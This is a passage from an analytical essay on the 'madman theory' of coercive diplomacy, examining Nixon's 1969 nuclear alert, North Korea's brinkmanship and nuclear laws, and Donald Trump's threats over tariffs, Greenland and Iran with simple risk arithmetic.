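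For the alert to work, the Soviets also had to notice it, connect it with Vietnam, believe that Nixon might go further, and decide to press Hanoi. Hanoi then had to give in. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the alert would have had about a 17% chance of working. The 70% figure is invented and seems generous, but the result falls between Kissinger's two estimates.

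Hanoi, on the other hand, did receive the summer's warnings, and it defied them. It may have thought Nixon was bluffing, and it had reason to, since he was withdrawing troops under pressure from a hostile public. But it may also have believed him and accepted the risk. Nixon was asking North Vietnam to withdraw its army from the South, which very likely meant giving up the aim it had pursued through years of war. If Hanoi considered this half as bad as the threatened attack, its critical risk (the highest chance of attack it would accept rather than comply) was 50%, and a slight suspicion that the president was mad would have made no difference.

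The same calculation gives Moscow a lower critical risk than Hanoi. Pressing an ally to concede would have hurt the Soviets much less than conceding would have hurt North Vietnam, and the Soviets had far more to lose in a war with the United States. That may be why Nixon and Kissinger put so much effort into frightening Moscow, but they needed the concession from Hanoi.

Only records of what Hanoi's leaders said to one another could show whether they disbelieved Nixon or discounted the harm. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against madman theory than its reputation suggests. There is no sign that either opponent was convinced Nixon was mad, so the episode does not show what happens when an opponent believes that about a leader. It does suggest that a sane leader would struggle to convince an opponent that he is mad within a year, even with a superpower's resources and aides willing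 to act the part.

### The danger that nobody saw

The alert created risks even though it gave Nixon no visible leverage. Tankers carrying up to 150 tons of fuel had to connect with nuclear-armed B-52s in mid-air. Suri points out that a gust of wind or a twitch of the controls could have caused a collision.

The readiness test also risked a misunderstanding, because the Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which commanders rehearsed the procedures for nuclear war. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets might intercept a practice message ordering the use of nuclear weapons while they could see real bombers standing down and ships falling silent. The extra message traffic might also have delayed urgent reports of how the Soviets were responding. Laird wanted to postpone the test, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited High Heels to officials in the Washington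 area.

Planners rejected some riskier ideas. They decided against sending more reconnaissance flights along the Soviet borders because they thought the chance of an incident was too high. Yet a week into the test, Laird's staff were still preparing questions about whether its risks were manageable, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his meeting of 20 October. In the same briefing, they asked whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese were picking up the signals at all.

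Nixon also lacked full control over the 1969 nuclear alert. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri found that officials fought some of his orders, ignored others and often carried them out only in part. They also found that some commanders went further than their instructions because it suited their own organisations. They call the outcome "the worst of all worlds", an alert that was both ineffective and dangerous.

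Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on this kind of imperfect control, but the other side has to know that control is imperfect. Nixon had somewhat increased the risk of war for both countries, and the Soviets apparently did not notice.

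## What North Korea's brinkmanship gained

North Korea has had a reputation for madness for decades, while Nixon struggled to seem mad to anyone. In 1994 the political scientist Richard Betts wrote that North Korea's government had shown its appetite for risk in "more consistently reckless provocations than any other government". David Kang quotes this in *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War* (2003) as typical of the experts who kept expecting North Korea to attack. Over the same decades North Korea obtained oil, food, cash and three meetings with an American president. It may have won some of these because its opponents thought it was mad, or because it had better leverage.

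Brinkmanship is the deliberate raising of a risk that both sides share, as when a climber roped to his partner moves closer to a cliff edge. A sane government can do this, so evidence that North Korea gained from brinkmanship does not by itself show that it gained from seeming mad.

### The reactor deal of 1994

In early 1993 international inspectors suspected that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, and asked to examine two sites at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect, after the United States agreed to talks.

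The talks stalled, and in March 1994 a North Korean negotiator told his South Korean counterpart that Seoul would become a "sea of fire". In May engineers began unloading the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, while the Clinton administration studied an air strike on Yongbyon and prepared to send more troops. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the nuclear programme. Kim died in July, but his government signed the Agreed Framework in October.

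| North Korea promised to | The United States promised to |
|---|---|
| Freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant, and eventually dismantle them | Arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs |
| Let inspectors monitor the freeze | Arrange 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready |
| Stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Give assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons |
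| Resume talks with South Korea | Move towards normal diplomatic and trade relations |

North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its past plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced. This was a retreat for Clinton, who had said in November 1993 that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, the analyst Michael Mazarr thought enforcing that position was too risky because it could have led to a war in Korea and the failure of South Korea's young democracy.

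The sums involved suggest that North Korea hardly needed a reputation for madness. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, expected a full war to kill up to a million people and do more than $1 trillion of economic damage. The reactors were likely to cost about $5 billion, most of it from South Korea and Japan. Dividing the cost of the reactors by the economic damage gives a critical risk of about 0.5%, without counting deaths. An official who was 99% sure that North Korea would not fight over Yongbyon still had good reason to settle, provided that settling removed most of the danger.

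In return, North Korea stopped making plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. It never got the reactors it was promised, because the international consortium building them abandoned the project in 2006. The concessions it did receive may have been a trade for the freeze rather than a surrender to its threats.

The bargaining soon resumed. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Enigma of The North* describes two alarms in August 1998, when a newspaper reported a suspected bomb-making site under a mountain and North Korea launched a three-stage missile over Japan. After Washington pledged more food aid, American inspectors visited the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. American officials denied that the food was payment for the visit. If it was, North Korea gained aid by granting access to an empty site.

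### Tests, a torpedo and a barrage

In October 2002 George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which offers another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor. Six governments then began talks in Beijing, and in September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons. But the US Treasury had just accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and about $25 million was soon frozen there.

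North Korea fired a long-range missile in July 2006 and carried out its first nuclear test that October. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but three months later an American envoy held the kind of two-sided talks in Berlin that Bush had been resisting. By February 2007 the six governments had agreed that North Korea would receive the equivalent of a million tons of fuel oil, in stages, if it shut down and disabled Yongbyon. North Korea also got the $25 million back, and in October 2008 the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

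This is the clearest case of a provocation followed by a concession, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other. Bush was by then struggling in Iraq, and his party had lost control of Congress. North Korea also made concessions, closing the reactor and blowing up its cooling tower. The talks collapsed in December 2008 over how to verify North Korea's declarations.

North Korea tested a second bomb in May 2009, and this time it received only more sanctions. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that he was "tired of buying the same horse twice". Americans trusted North Korea's assurances less because they had learned that it might take their payment and later restart whatever it had stopped. Nothing suggests that they also thought it saner than they had in 2006.

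In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, which North Korea denied. In November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. These were the most reckless acts of the period, and they brought North Korea no reward. South Korea cut off most trade after the sinking and gave its forces more freedom to return fire after the shelling. When South Korea held a live-fire drill on the island that December, North Korea first threatened a worse attack, then announced that the drill was not worth a response.

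Harvey Simon, a former security analyst at Harvard, suggests in *Kim Jong-un and the “Madman Theory” of Diplomacy* that North Korea carries out limited attacks because a bluff repeated too often stops working. On that view, the benefit of the 2010 attacks would come later, when other countries feared North Korea's threats. In February 2012 the United States offered 240,000 tons of food aid in exchange for a halt to missile tests, nuclear tests and uranium enrichment. North Korea had shown visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant in November 2010, so it had something new to bargain with. The deal collapsed within weeks, when North Korea announced a rocket launch, and the United States never delivered the food.

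### Fire and fury

Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, took power at the end of 2011. In July 2017 he twice tested a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. On 8 August Donald Trump, then in his first year as president, said that further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen".

Within hours North Korea replied that it was studying a plan to fire four missiles into the sea around Guam, an American island with a large air base. Its generals named the Japanese prefectures the missiles would cross and said they would fly for 1,065 seconds and land 30 to 40 kilometres from the coast. The generals did not seem to have lost control of themselves, since their plan timed the flight to the second and aimed the missiles at open water. A week later Kim said he would watch the Americans for a while longer.

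Kim kept testing. North Korea fired a missile over Japan on 29 August and carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test on 3 September. That month, Trump told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" North Korea and that Kim was on a suicide mission. Kim called Trump a "mentally deranged U.S. dotard", and Trump called Kim "obviously a madman". In late November North Korea tested an even larger missile, and Kim then declared his nuclear force complete.

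The insults are poor evidence of what either side believed. That September, the Washington Post reported that North Korean officials had been approaching analysts with Republican connections for help in understanding Trump, so he probably did strike them as unpredictable. American officials disagreed about Kim. In August the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, questioned whether classical deterrence could apply to such a regime. In October Yong Suk Lee, a senior CIA official on Korea, said publicly that Kim was a rational actor with a clear purpose.

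McMaster's doubt did not help Kim. If deterrence could not restrain him once he had a working arsenal, that was an argument for attacking before he had one, much as Bush officials had argued about Saddam Hussein. As McManus would predict, being seen as mad in all matters was dangerous for Kim.

In January 2018 Kim offered to send athletes to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. In March South Korean envoys brought Trump an invitation to meet Kim, and Trump accepted. They met in Singapore on 12 June. Kim promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and Trump promised security guarantees and suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

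The threats Trump and Kim exchanged in 2017 are weak evidence about whether such threats work, because so much else changed at the same time. Trump could claim success because Kim paused his tests, and Kim could claim it because Trump gave him a summit, which no sitting American president had given his father or grandfather. But Kim paused after testing the weapons he wanted, when he had less need to continue. Sanctions had also closed off most of his exports, with China's help, and a new South Korean president was eager to talk.

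At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the main economic sanctions. Trump wanted more, and Kim went home without an agreement, according to The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026). A short third meeting that June, on the border between the two Koreas, did not repair the damage.

The Hanoi summit failed partly because Kim could not be sure that nobody would overthrow him once he had disarmed. He knew that Qaddafi had given up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and died in a revolt backed by Western air power in 2011. North Korean officials had said at the time that Libya's disarmament was a trick to make the country easier to invade. Trump's alarming behaviour may have made Kim more eager to talk, but it can hardly have made him trust American promises more.

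### Refusing to sell

By late 2026 Trump was courting Kim and getting no reply. He had called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power." *Трамп хочет встретиться с Ким Чен Ыном уже этой осенью* (24 Канал, 2026) mentions that he had also cut back exercises with South Korea because of his good relations with Kim. *De ce nu s-a întâlnit Trump cu Kim Jong Un* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that in early November Kim's influential sister, Kim Yo Jong, saw no reason to resume talks with a hostile country. Trump left Asia on 19 November without a meeting, while North Korean state media showed Kim at a ski resort, a sacred mountain and a naval university.

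The reported American offers were large. Super Express' *Trump wyciągnął rękę do Kim Dzong Una. Nie osiągnięto porozumienia* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account, by way of a South Korean newspaper, that Washington considered formally ending the Korean War and dropping its demand for complete disarmament in return for limits on nuclear and missile tests. Kim held out for recognition as a nuclear state. In the same account, a North Korean diplomat threw an unopened letter from Trump back at an American diplomat. This third-hand report deserves some caution, but Kim's public terms are consistent with it. Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) records that Kim said in February that relations could be good if the United States respected North Korea's constitutional status, which includes being nuclear-armed.

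Kim could wait because he was stronger. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimated that North Korea had roughly 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and was producing enough material each year for 7 to 18 more. Russia was also giving it economic and military support in return for soldiers and weapons for the war against Ukraine. This exchange with a partner may be North Korea's most valuable bargain since the Cold War. North Korea also kept testing weapons, with launches on 3 and 12 October reported by Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*. South Korea's military interpreted the first launch as a protest against South Korea's new missile.

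### A reputation or a calculation

The political scientist Denny Roy applied madman theory to the regime during the first nuclear crisis, in *North Korea and the "Madman" theory* (1994). On this reading, the leaders are calculating and exploit other people's doubts about whether they are. In a later article, Roy rejected the view that the regime is simply irrational. He thought its provocations served to deter stronger enemies and increase its leverage when it demanded payments and concessions.

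The rival reading also treats North Korea's leaders as calculating, but gives little credit to their reputation for madness. Scott Snyder interviewed American and South Korean negotiators for *Negotiating on the Edge* (1999) and found a consistent style, which he traced partly to the regime's origins in guerrilla warfare against Japan. North Korean diplomats manufacture a crisis, set deadlines, walk out and come back, because a poor country with few allies has little else to bargain with. Foreign negotiators who had seen several walkouts would expect the diplomats to return and could plan for it, which makes the pattern a poor basis for seeming mad.

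Victor Cha and David Kang debated how dangerous this weakness was in *Nuclear North Korea* (2003). Cha thought that if a rational regime expected its position to keep getting worse, limited violence could seem better than doing nothing, because it might frighten others into a new bargain. Kang replied that deterrence had worked for fifty years. In *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War*, he observed that North Korea had kept falling further behind its enemies and that, according to theories of war, it had little reason to attack as it did so.

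The main dispute is therefore not whether the leaders are sane. Lohschelder (2017), in *Why North Korean Foreign Policy Is Rational*, tests strict and looser definitions of rationality on the Agreed Framework and South Korea's "Sunshine Policy" of engagement. The looser definitions include prospect theory, in which people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Almost any policy can count as rational if the definition is loose enough, so calling North Korea's policy rational does not settle why its opponents made concessions.

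North Korea was paid for agreeing to limit its nuclear programme. The deals of 1994 and 2007 paid it to shut down Yongbyon, and in 2012 Washington offered food in return for a halt to tests and enrichment. Other governments paid less once they doubted that such limits would last. If perceived madness had brought in the payments, the wildest behaviour should have brought the largest, but the 2010 attacks killed 50 people and earned nothing.

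North Korea also gained in quieter times, and apparently got more from a South Korean government that wanted reconciliation than from one it had frightened. Under the Sunshine Policy, which ran from 1998 to early 2008, South Korea sent regular shipments of rice and fertiliser. Before the first summit between the two Koreas in 2000, North Korea secretly received about $500 million, most of it from the Hyundai group for business rights.

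The artillery within range of Seoul helps explain why nobody bombed Yongbyon in 1994 or retaliated heavily in 2010. But it has been there throughout, so it cannot explain why some provocations won concessions and others did not. North Korea also doesn't need to seem mad for others to believe it would shell Seoul if attacked, because a regime that is already under attack and expects to be destroyed has little left to lose by firing. Shelling Seoul because the South refused to send rice would be suicidal, so North Korea would have to seem mad to make that threat believable. None of the main deals looks like a concession to a threat of that sort. In May 2026 Kim ordered more long-range artillery for the border, aimed at Seoul and the American headquarters in South Korea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*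 (2026).

North Korea also gained from looking fragile, which required no threat. Its opponents feared that the regime would collapse, and this gave them another reason to make concessions. China and South Korea did not want millions of refugees or a struggle over loose weapons. In 1994 some American officials reportedly expected the regime to fall before anyone finished the reactors, in which case the promise to build them would have cost little.

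Even if these explanations are right, seeming mad may have helped North Korea. Clinton's advisers may have rated the risk of war slightly higher because the regime seemed strange, and with a critical risk of only half a percent, a slight increase could have been enough. But the artillery, the plutonium and the regime's desperation would probably have pushed their estimate past that threshold anyway, so the case for seeming mad is weaker than the list of payments suggests.

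### A law that promises an automatic strike

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear weapons. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands them, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan made in advance. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by the Stimson Center's website 38 North, quotes this wording from the English version by the state news agency KCNA.

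The automatic-strike clause in North Korea's law is a public claim of uncontrollability, more careful than Khrushchev's boast that his rockets would "fly automatically". South Korea has long planned to strike the North's leaders if war seems imminent, hoping that nobody would then give the order to launch. Through the law, North Korea warns South Korean planners that killing Kim would not prevent a launch. The law doesn't claim that Kim is angry or deluded, and it offers some assurance by making the automatic strike conditional on an attack. That condition also makes the threat of little use for extracting oil or food.

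Kim presented the whole law as a commitment, saying it drew an "irretrievable line" against bargaining over the weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. But the same law gives him "all decisive powers" over them, and a government in which one man decides everything can reverse its commitments.

Analysts differ on what "automatically" means. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu likens the arrangement to Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was dead. He expects North Korea to try to build such a system eventually, which implies that it may not have had one when it passed the law. The 38 North analysis notes that the law also provides for a command body, appointed by Kim, to help him from the decision to the launch, so people would be involved in the process.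 According to the analysis, the most likely arrangement is an order prepared in advance, which Kim would pass to his commanders if he feared an attack and which no successor would be entitled to reconsider.

North Korea added its nuclear policy to its constitution in 2023, and the version that parliament adopted in March 2026 goes further. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority" to the state nuclear command organisation. South Korea released the text in May. North Korea published it in November, confirming the earlier reports, according to Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*.

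Article 89 of the constitution says "may delegate", which leaves the choice with Kim. It does not require an automatic strike if an enemy kills him, although some newspapers reported that the constitution now does. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* is one such report. It connects the change with the American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's leaders in 2026. But the words it quotes come from Article 3 of the nuclear law and closely match the 2022 text, so events in Iran cannot have produced them.

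According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the new article probably writes down an existing practice and does not change who can launch. Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul, believes it could let a response go ahead automatically if Kim were unable to decide (Kwon, *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, 2026). Delegation might allow this, but only if Kim had handed over the authority in time and his officers used it. The Institute for the Study of War considers it unclear whether he would ever delegate it, and he has replaced his senior generals so often that he seems not to trust them much.

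An article in War on the Rocks argues that putting nuclear command into the constitution means more than putting it into military doctrine, partly because the government can no longer deny it. Yet the same revision deleted the goal of reunifying Korea, which had been central to the state since Kim's grandfather founded it, so a later revision could remove Article 89 too. As a commitment, the text is closer to Kennedy's announcement about missiles in Cuba, which made backing down harder, than to a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which makes swerving impossible.

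Outsiders can read the law and observe missile launches and nuclear strike drills, but they cannot inspect a standing launch order, find out who holds the launch codes, or know whether an officer would carry out a dead leader's order. North Korea cannot easily prove its claim without revealing how the mechanism works. According to the 38 North analysis, an automatic system would probably not convince anyone who expected it to break down under the stress of war.

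North Korea may not need to convince its enemies fully. Suppose South Korea valued killing Kim at the start of a war at 10 and put the harm from a nuclear strike on Seoul at 1,000. Its critical risk would be 1%, so it should hold back if it thought there was even a 2% chance that the order existed and would work. But if South Korea believes that Kim is about to launch anyway, holding back won't keep it safe, and even an imperfect chance of stopping him may be worth taking.

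A working system would also endanger everyone, including Kim. A failed radio link or a misread exercise might look like the command system "in danger" that the law describes, and APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns of nuclear use through accident and miscommunication. The absence of any air strike aimed at killing Kim since 2022 does not show that the law deterred one, because nobody had tried before 2022 either, when North Korea already had its artillery and nuclear weapons.

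## Whether the pose survives repeated use by Donald Trump

Donald Trump advertised his unpredictability before he held any office. In *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner recalls that in 2015 Trump quoted another businessman's praise for his "certain unpredictability". He later told a campaign audience that the United States had to "be more unpredictable". By the end of 2026 he had been president for nearly six years and had threatened allies and enemies with tariffs, annexation and war. Nixon's threats of 1969 were over within a year, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a leader repeats the pose.

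James Boys, a research fellow at University College London, thinks the pose can work. His book *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* follows presidents from Nixon to Trump who used calculated unpredictability in foreign policy. According to the summary in the Center for the National Interest's *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026), he argues that this unpredictability "can terrify adversaries into submission, but at enormous risk". In the book's opening pages, quoted in The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, Boys suggests that Trump may have adopted "an extreme form of coercive bargaining". The notes to Conflicted's interview with Boys, *Is Donald Trump mad?*, describe the aim as making an adversary see "even a one percent chance" of overwhelming force, the same figure Ellsberg used in 1959.

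Boys contrasts Nixon's hidden, tightly controlled version of the madman pose with Trump's public spectacle. Moscow hardly noticed Nixon's alert. Publicity solves that problem, but it also lets every opponent check whether Trump carried out his earlier threats.

### How retreats weaken the next threat

Benjamin Giltner of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Defense News that a madman loses credibility as his threats become more frequent or outlandish. He compared Trump to the boy who cried wolf, citing his threats to North Korea, NATO and Greenland. The Spectator's *Trump* likewise describes his unpredictability as "becoming all too predictable".

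Bayes' rule shows how quickly a leader's threats could lose credibility. Suppose, using invented figures, that a target sees a 10% chance that the leader carries out half of his most extreme threats and a 90% chance that he never carries them out. If the target defies one such threat and nothing happens, the 10% falls to about 5%. After three such threats, it falls to about 1%.

| Threats defied without consequence | Chance that he carries out the next one | Better choice if the critical risk is 1% |
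|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Comply |
| 1 | 2.6% | Comply |
| 2 | 1.4% | Comply |
| 3 | 0.7% | Resist |
| 4 | 0.3% | Resist |

The leader can make up for this by threatening something worse. If the harm were ten times as great, the critical risk would fall to 0.1%, and the target should still comply after four retreats. That gives him a reason to use more extreme language each time, although the target may think he is less likely to carry out a more extreme threat.

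If he carries out even one threat, the estimate in this example jumps to 50%. Trump has carried out some of his threats. In June 2025, when he was considering an attack on Iran's nuclear sites, he said that "nobody knows what I'm going to do" (Yi 2026, *Toothless and Faithless*), and he bombed them within days. He later intervened in Venezuela, and in February 2026 he went to war with Iran.

When Trump drops a threat because the target has given in, that is not evidence that he was bluffing. He has kept his side of the bargain, which should make his next assurance easier to believe. The effect of his record therefore depends on who gave way each time, and people tend to disagree about that in his disputes.

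### Tariffs and Canada's refusal

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, then suspended the higher rates for most countries a week later, after markets had fallen sharply. By May a Financial Times columnist had given investors the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out". Yet in July the European Union, which he had threatened with a 30% tariff from 1 August, accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States. His retreats had evidently not made his threats ineffective. But European leaders did not need to think Trump mad to take him seriously, because a sane president can also impose a tariff.

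On 20 July 2026 Trump signed proclamations imposing 50% tariffs on about $20 billion a year of Canadian goods, from cement to hockey sticks. The White House accused Canada of discriminating against American cars, alcohol and dairy products. The tariffs were due to start on 19 August. According to Xinhua's *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?* (2026), on the 18th Trump postponed them by three days, saying the two sides had a deal and only had to finish the documents. The talks collapsed on the 21st, and the tariffs began just after midnight.

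Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed the failure of the talks on new American terms that would have restricted Canada's trade agreements with other countries and weakened its protections for the French language. "They asked too much and they offered too little," he said (Vanguard, *Canada slaps retaliatory tariffs on US after talks fail*, 2026). He announced matching tariffs from 8 September.

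Carney suspended the talks knowing that the tariffs would start within hours, so he was not betting that Trump would back down. He preferred the tariffs to the deal on offer, partly because the late changes "called into question the reliability of any deal". Canada had already made concessions, and more demands followed. 444's *A kanadai miniszterelnök dollárról dollárra torolná meg Trump vámháborújának minden egyes tételét* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, mentions American complaints about fentanyl trafficking and advertisements against the tariffs.

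A week before the talks collapsed, the Canadian columnist Andrew Coyne explained the reasoning in an interview quoted in *Carney Ends Trade Talks as Trump Moves the Goalposts* (Hislop, 2026). He said that "if you lose no matter what you do", you might as well do what you think best for the country. Using the earlier arithmetic, suppose the tariffs would cost Canada 10 and the deal would cost it 4. Canada should sign only if that lowers the chance of the tariffs by more than 40 percentage points. If it fully believes Trump's threat but thinks there is a 70% chance that he will impose the tariffs even if it signs, it should refuse, because signing would lower the chance by only 30 points.

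American officials gave a different account. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington had offered lower tariffs on steel, aluminium, cars and lumber, and his office accused Canada of making new demands and going back on commitments. If this is right, the talks may have failed for ordinary reasons that had little to do with Trump's reputation. Khaleej Times' *Canada to retaliate for US tariffs, worsening ties after talks fail* (2026) reported that no new talks were scheduled at the end of August, and that Carney had said support for affected industries might last for years.

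### Greenland

In January 2026 Trump demanded that Denmark sell Greenland to the United States. On the 17th he threatened eight European members of NATO with a 10% tariff from 1 February, rising to 25% in June, until the United States could buy the island. Denmark refused to give up sovereignty, and European governments discussed retaliation. On the 21st Trump ruled out using force. He then dropped the tariff threat after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and said they had the framework of a future deal.

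Trump could claim that his threat had opened negotiations about Arctic security, while Denmark could claim that it had defied him and kept the island. A few days later, *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (Latham, 2026) described Trump as repeatedly raising and then ruling out tariffs and military force. In July, Yi still listed Greenland among the places Trump had "mused about" annexing.

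Denmark's refusal is not strong evidence that Trump's threats had lost their force. A government asked to hand over territory will accept a high risk of the threat being carried out before it concedes, and might well refuse even if it expected the tariff to be imposed.

### The deadline of 7 April

The war with Iran is the hardest test, because Trump threatened to do something a sane president would hardly do. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran responded by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Trump demanded that Iran reopen it. IBTimes Australia's *Trump Strait of Hormuz Threats 2026* (2026) reports that he gave Iran 48 hours, then extended the deadline several times. On Easter Sunday he announced that Tuesday would be "Power Plant Day,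 and Bridge Day".

The deadline was 8 p.m. in Washington on Tuesday, 7 April. Soon after 8 a.m. that day, Trump posted, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again," and added, "I don't want that to happen, but it probably will." News Ghana's *Trump Threatens to Destroy Iran Tonight as Hormuz Deadline Looms* quotes the rest of the post, in which he hoped that "less radicalized minds" in Tehran might yet produce something wonderful.

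Trump's second sentence is close to a claim of uncontrollability. He would have to order the attack himself, but he wrote about it as if he were predicting someone else's decision. He also held out some hope that Iran could still avoid it.

That day air strikes hit two bridges and a railway station, and American forces attacked military targets on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port. In the afternoon Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publicly asked Trump to extend the deadline by two weeks and Iran to open the strait for the same period. Trump announced a ceasefire just over an hour before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump delays Iran infrastructure strike by 2 weeks* (2026).

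Trump said he would suspend the attacks for two weeks if Iran agreed to the "COMPLETE, IMMEDIATE, and SAFE OPENING" of the strait. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said instead that Iran would agree if the attacks on it stopped. Iran's Supreme National Security Council accepted the ceasefire but said the war was not over. Talks were to begin in Islamabad that Friday.

Trump said he had held off because Pakistani officials asked him to. This showed that he had been able to stop the attack all along, which should make him less convincing if he writes "it probably will" about his own decision again.

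### The strait after the ceasefire

Iran kept restricting shipping, and the United States began a naval blockade. In mid-June Trump declared a deal with Iran complete and authorised the navy to lift the blockade, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. deal with Iran "is now complete"* (2026). The Strait of Hormuz reopened, but Iran asked ships to register and planned to charge them tolls from mid-August. Talks in Doha produced no progress on Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

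In late June, after an exchange of attacks, Trump warned that Iran "will no longer exist", according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens to annihilate Iran after new exchange of attacks* (2026). No concession followed, as one had in April. The United States resumed its attacks on 8 July, and Iran moved to close the strait again four days later, according to News' *Iran says reopening Hormuz ‘not difficult’ if US accepts Tehran’s conditions* (2026). Trump then brought back the blockade and announced a 20% toll on ships using the strait. He dropped the toll a day later, according to Raw Story's *'Madman' Trump alarms expert after backing down from 'infelicitous' threat* (2026).

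In August, Trump appeared ready to let Iran and Oman manage the Strait of Hormuz in the hope that Iran would later give way on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). Edwards's *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open* (2026) reports that in September he rejected an Iranian offer on the strait but kept the talks open.

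By early December Trump was saying he did not need an agreement. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions, including lifting the blockade and sanctions. "No exceptions. No discounts," he wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

The strait was partly open. Gulf producers exported about 80% as much oil in November as before the war, and about two-thirds of those exports passed through the strait in American-protected convoys, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. At least 19 vessels came under attack in or near the strait that month. Oil cost over 30% more than before the war, and Iranian consumer prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year earlier. The two governments had settled into something like the contest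 that Abreu and Gul describe, in which each side insists that it will never accept less than it demands and the delay hurts both.

### Two readings of one evening

People who think the April threat worked can point to its timing. Weeks of bombing and several deadlines had not reopened the strait. Trump threatened the whole country in the morning, and by evening Iran had accepted a ceasefire that required it to let ships through. He had not needed to destroy the power stations. On Boys's account, the threat could work if Iran's leaders saw even a slight chance that Trump meant what he wrote.

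Giltner judges the threat by what happened before and after it. The strait was open until the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and it was still restricted after the ceasefire. At best, Trump had won a promise to lift restrictions that the war had brought about. Iran's later plans for registration and tolls support this reading, because it had not controlled shipping in that way before the war.

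Giltner is less convincing when he says that Trump misapplied a theory of deterrence by using it for compellence, because Ellsberg's blackmailer and Nixon both made demands. Giltner also doubts that the United States could back up its threats, since it had fired about 850 of its 3,100 Tomahawk missiles in a little over four weeks and makes only about 90 a year. The missile supply does limit a long war, but aircraft could have hit bridges and power stations with other weapons.

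Ellsberg's arithmetic suggests both readings may be partly right. Iran would give up little by opening the strait for two weeks, because it could close it again, so it could have made this concession even if it saw only a very small chance that Trump meant his threat. The same chance would have been too small to make Iran give up its hold on the strait or its nuclear programme, and Iran gave up neither.

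But the threat may have contributed nothing. Iran was under attack on the day it agreed, and we can't know whether it would have agreed in April 2026 if a calmer president had had the same bombers. Trump also had his own reasons to stop. American petrol prices had risen by nearly 39% since the war began, and several Democrats and some conservatives were calling on the Cabinet to remove him from office.

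The discussions among Iran's leaders are not public. Iran's Revolutionary Guards called Trump's threats baseless, and three weeks later *How boundaries of performative madness collapsed in Trump-Iran case* (Abdolhosseinzadeh, 2026), an article in the newspaper Iran Daily, treated them as a performance. These statements don't show whether the threats frightened Iran's leaders, because frightened officials would have had every reason to say the same.

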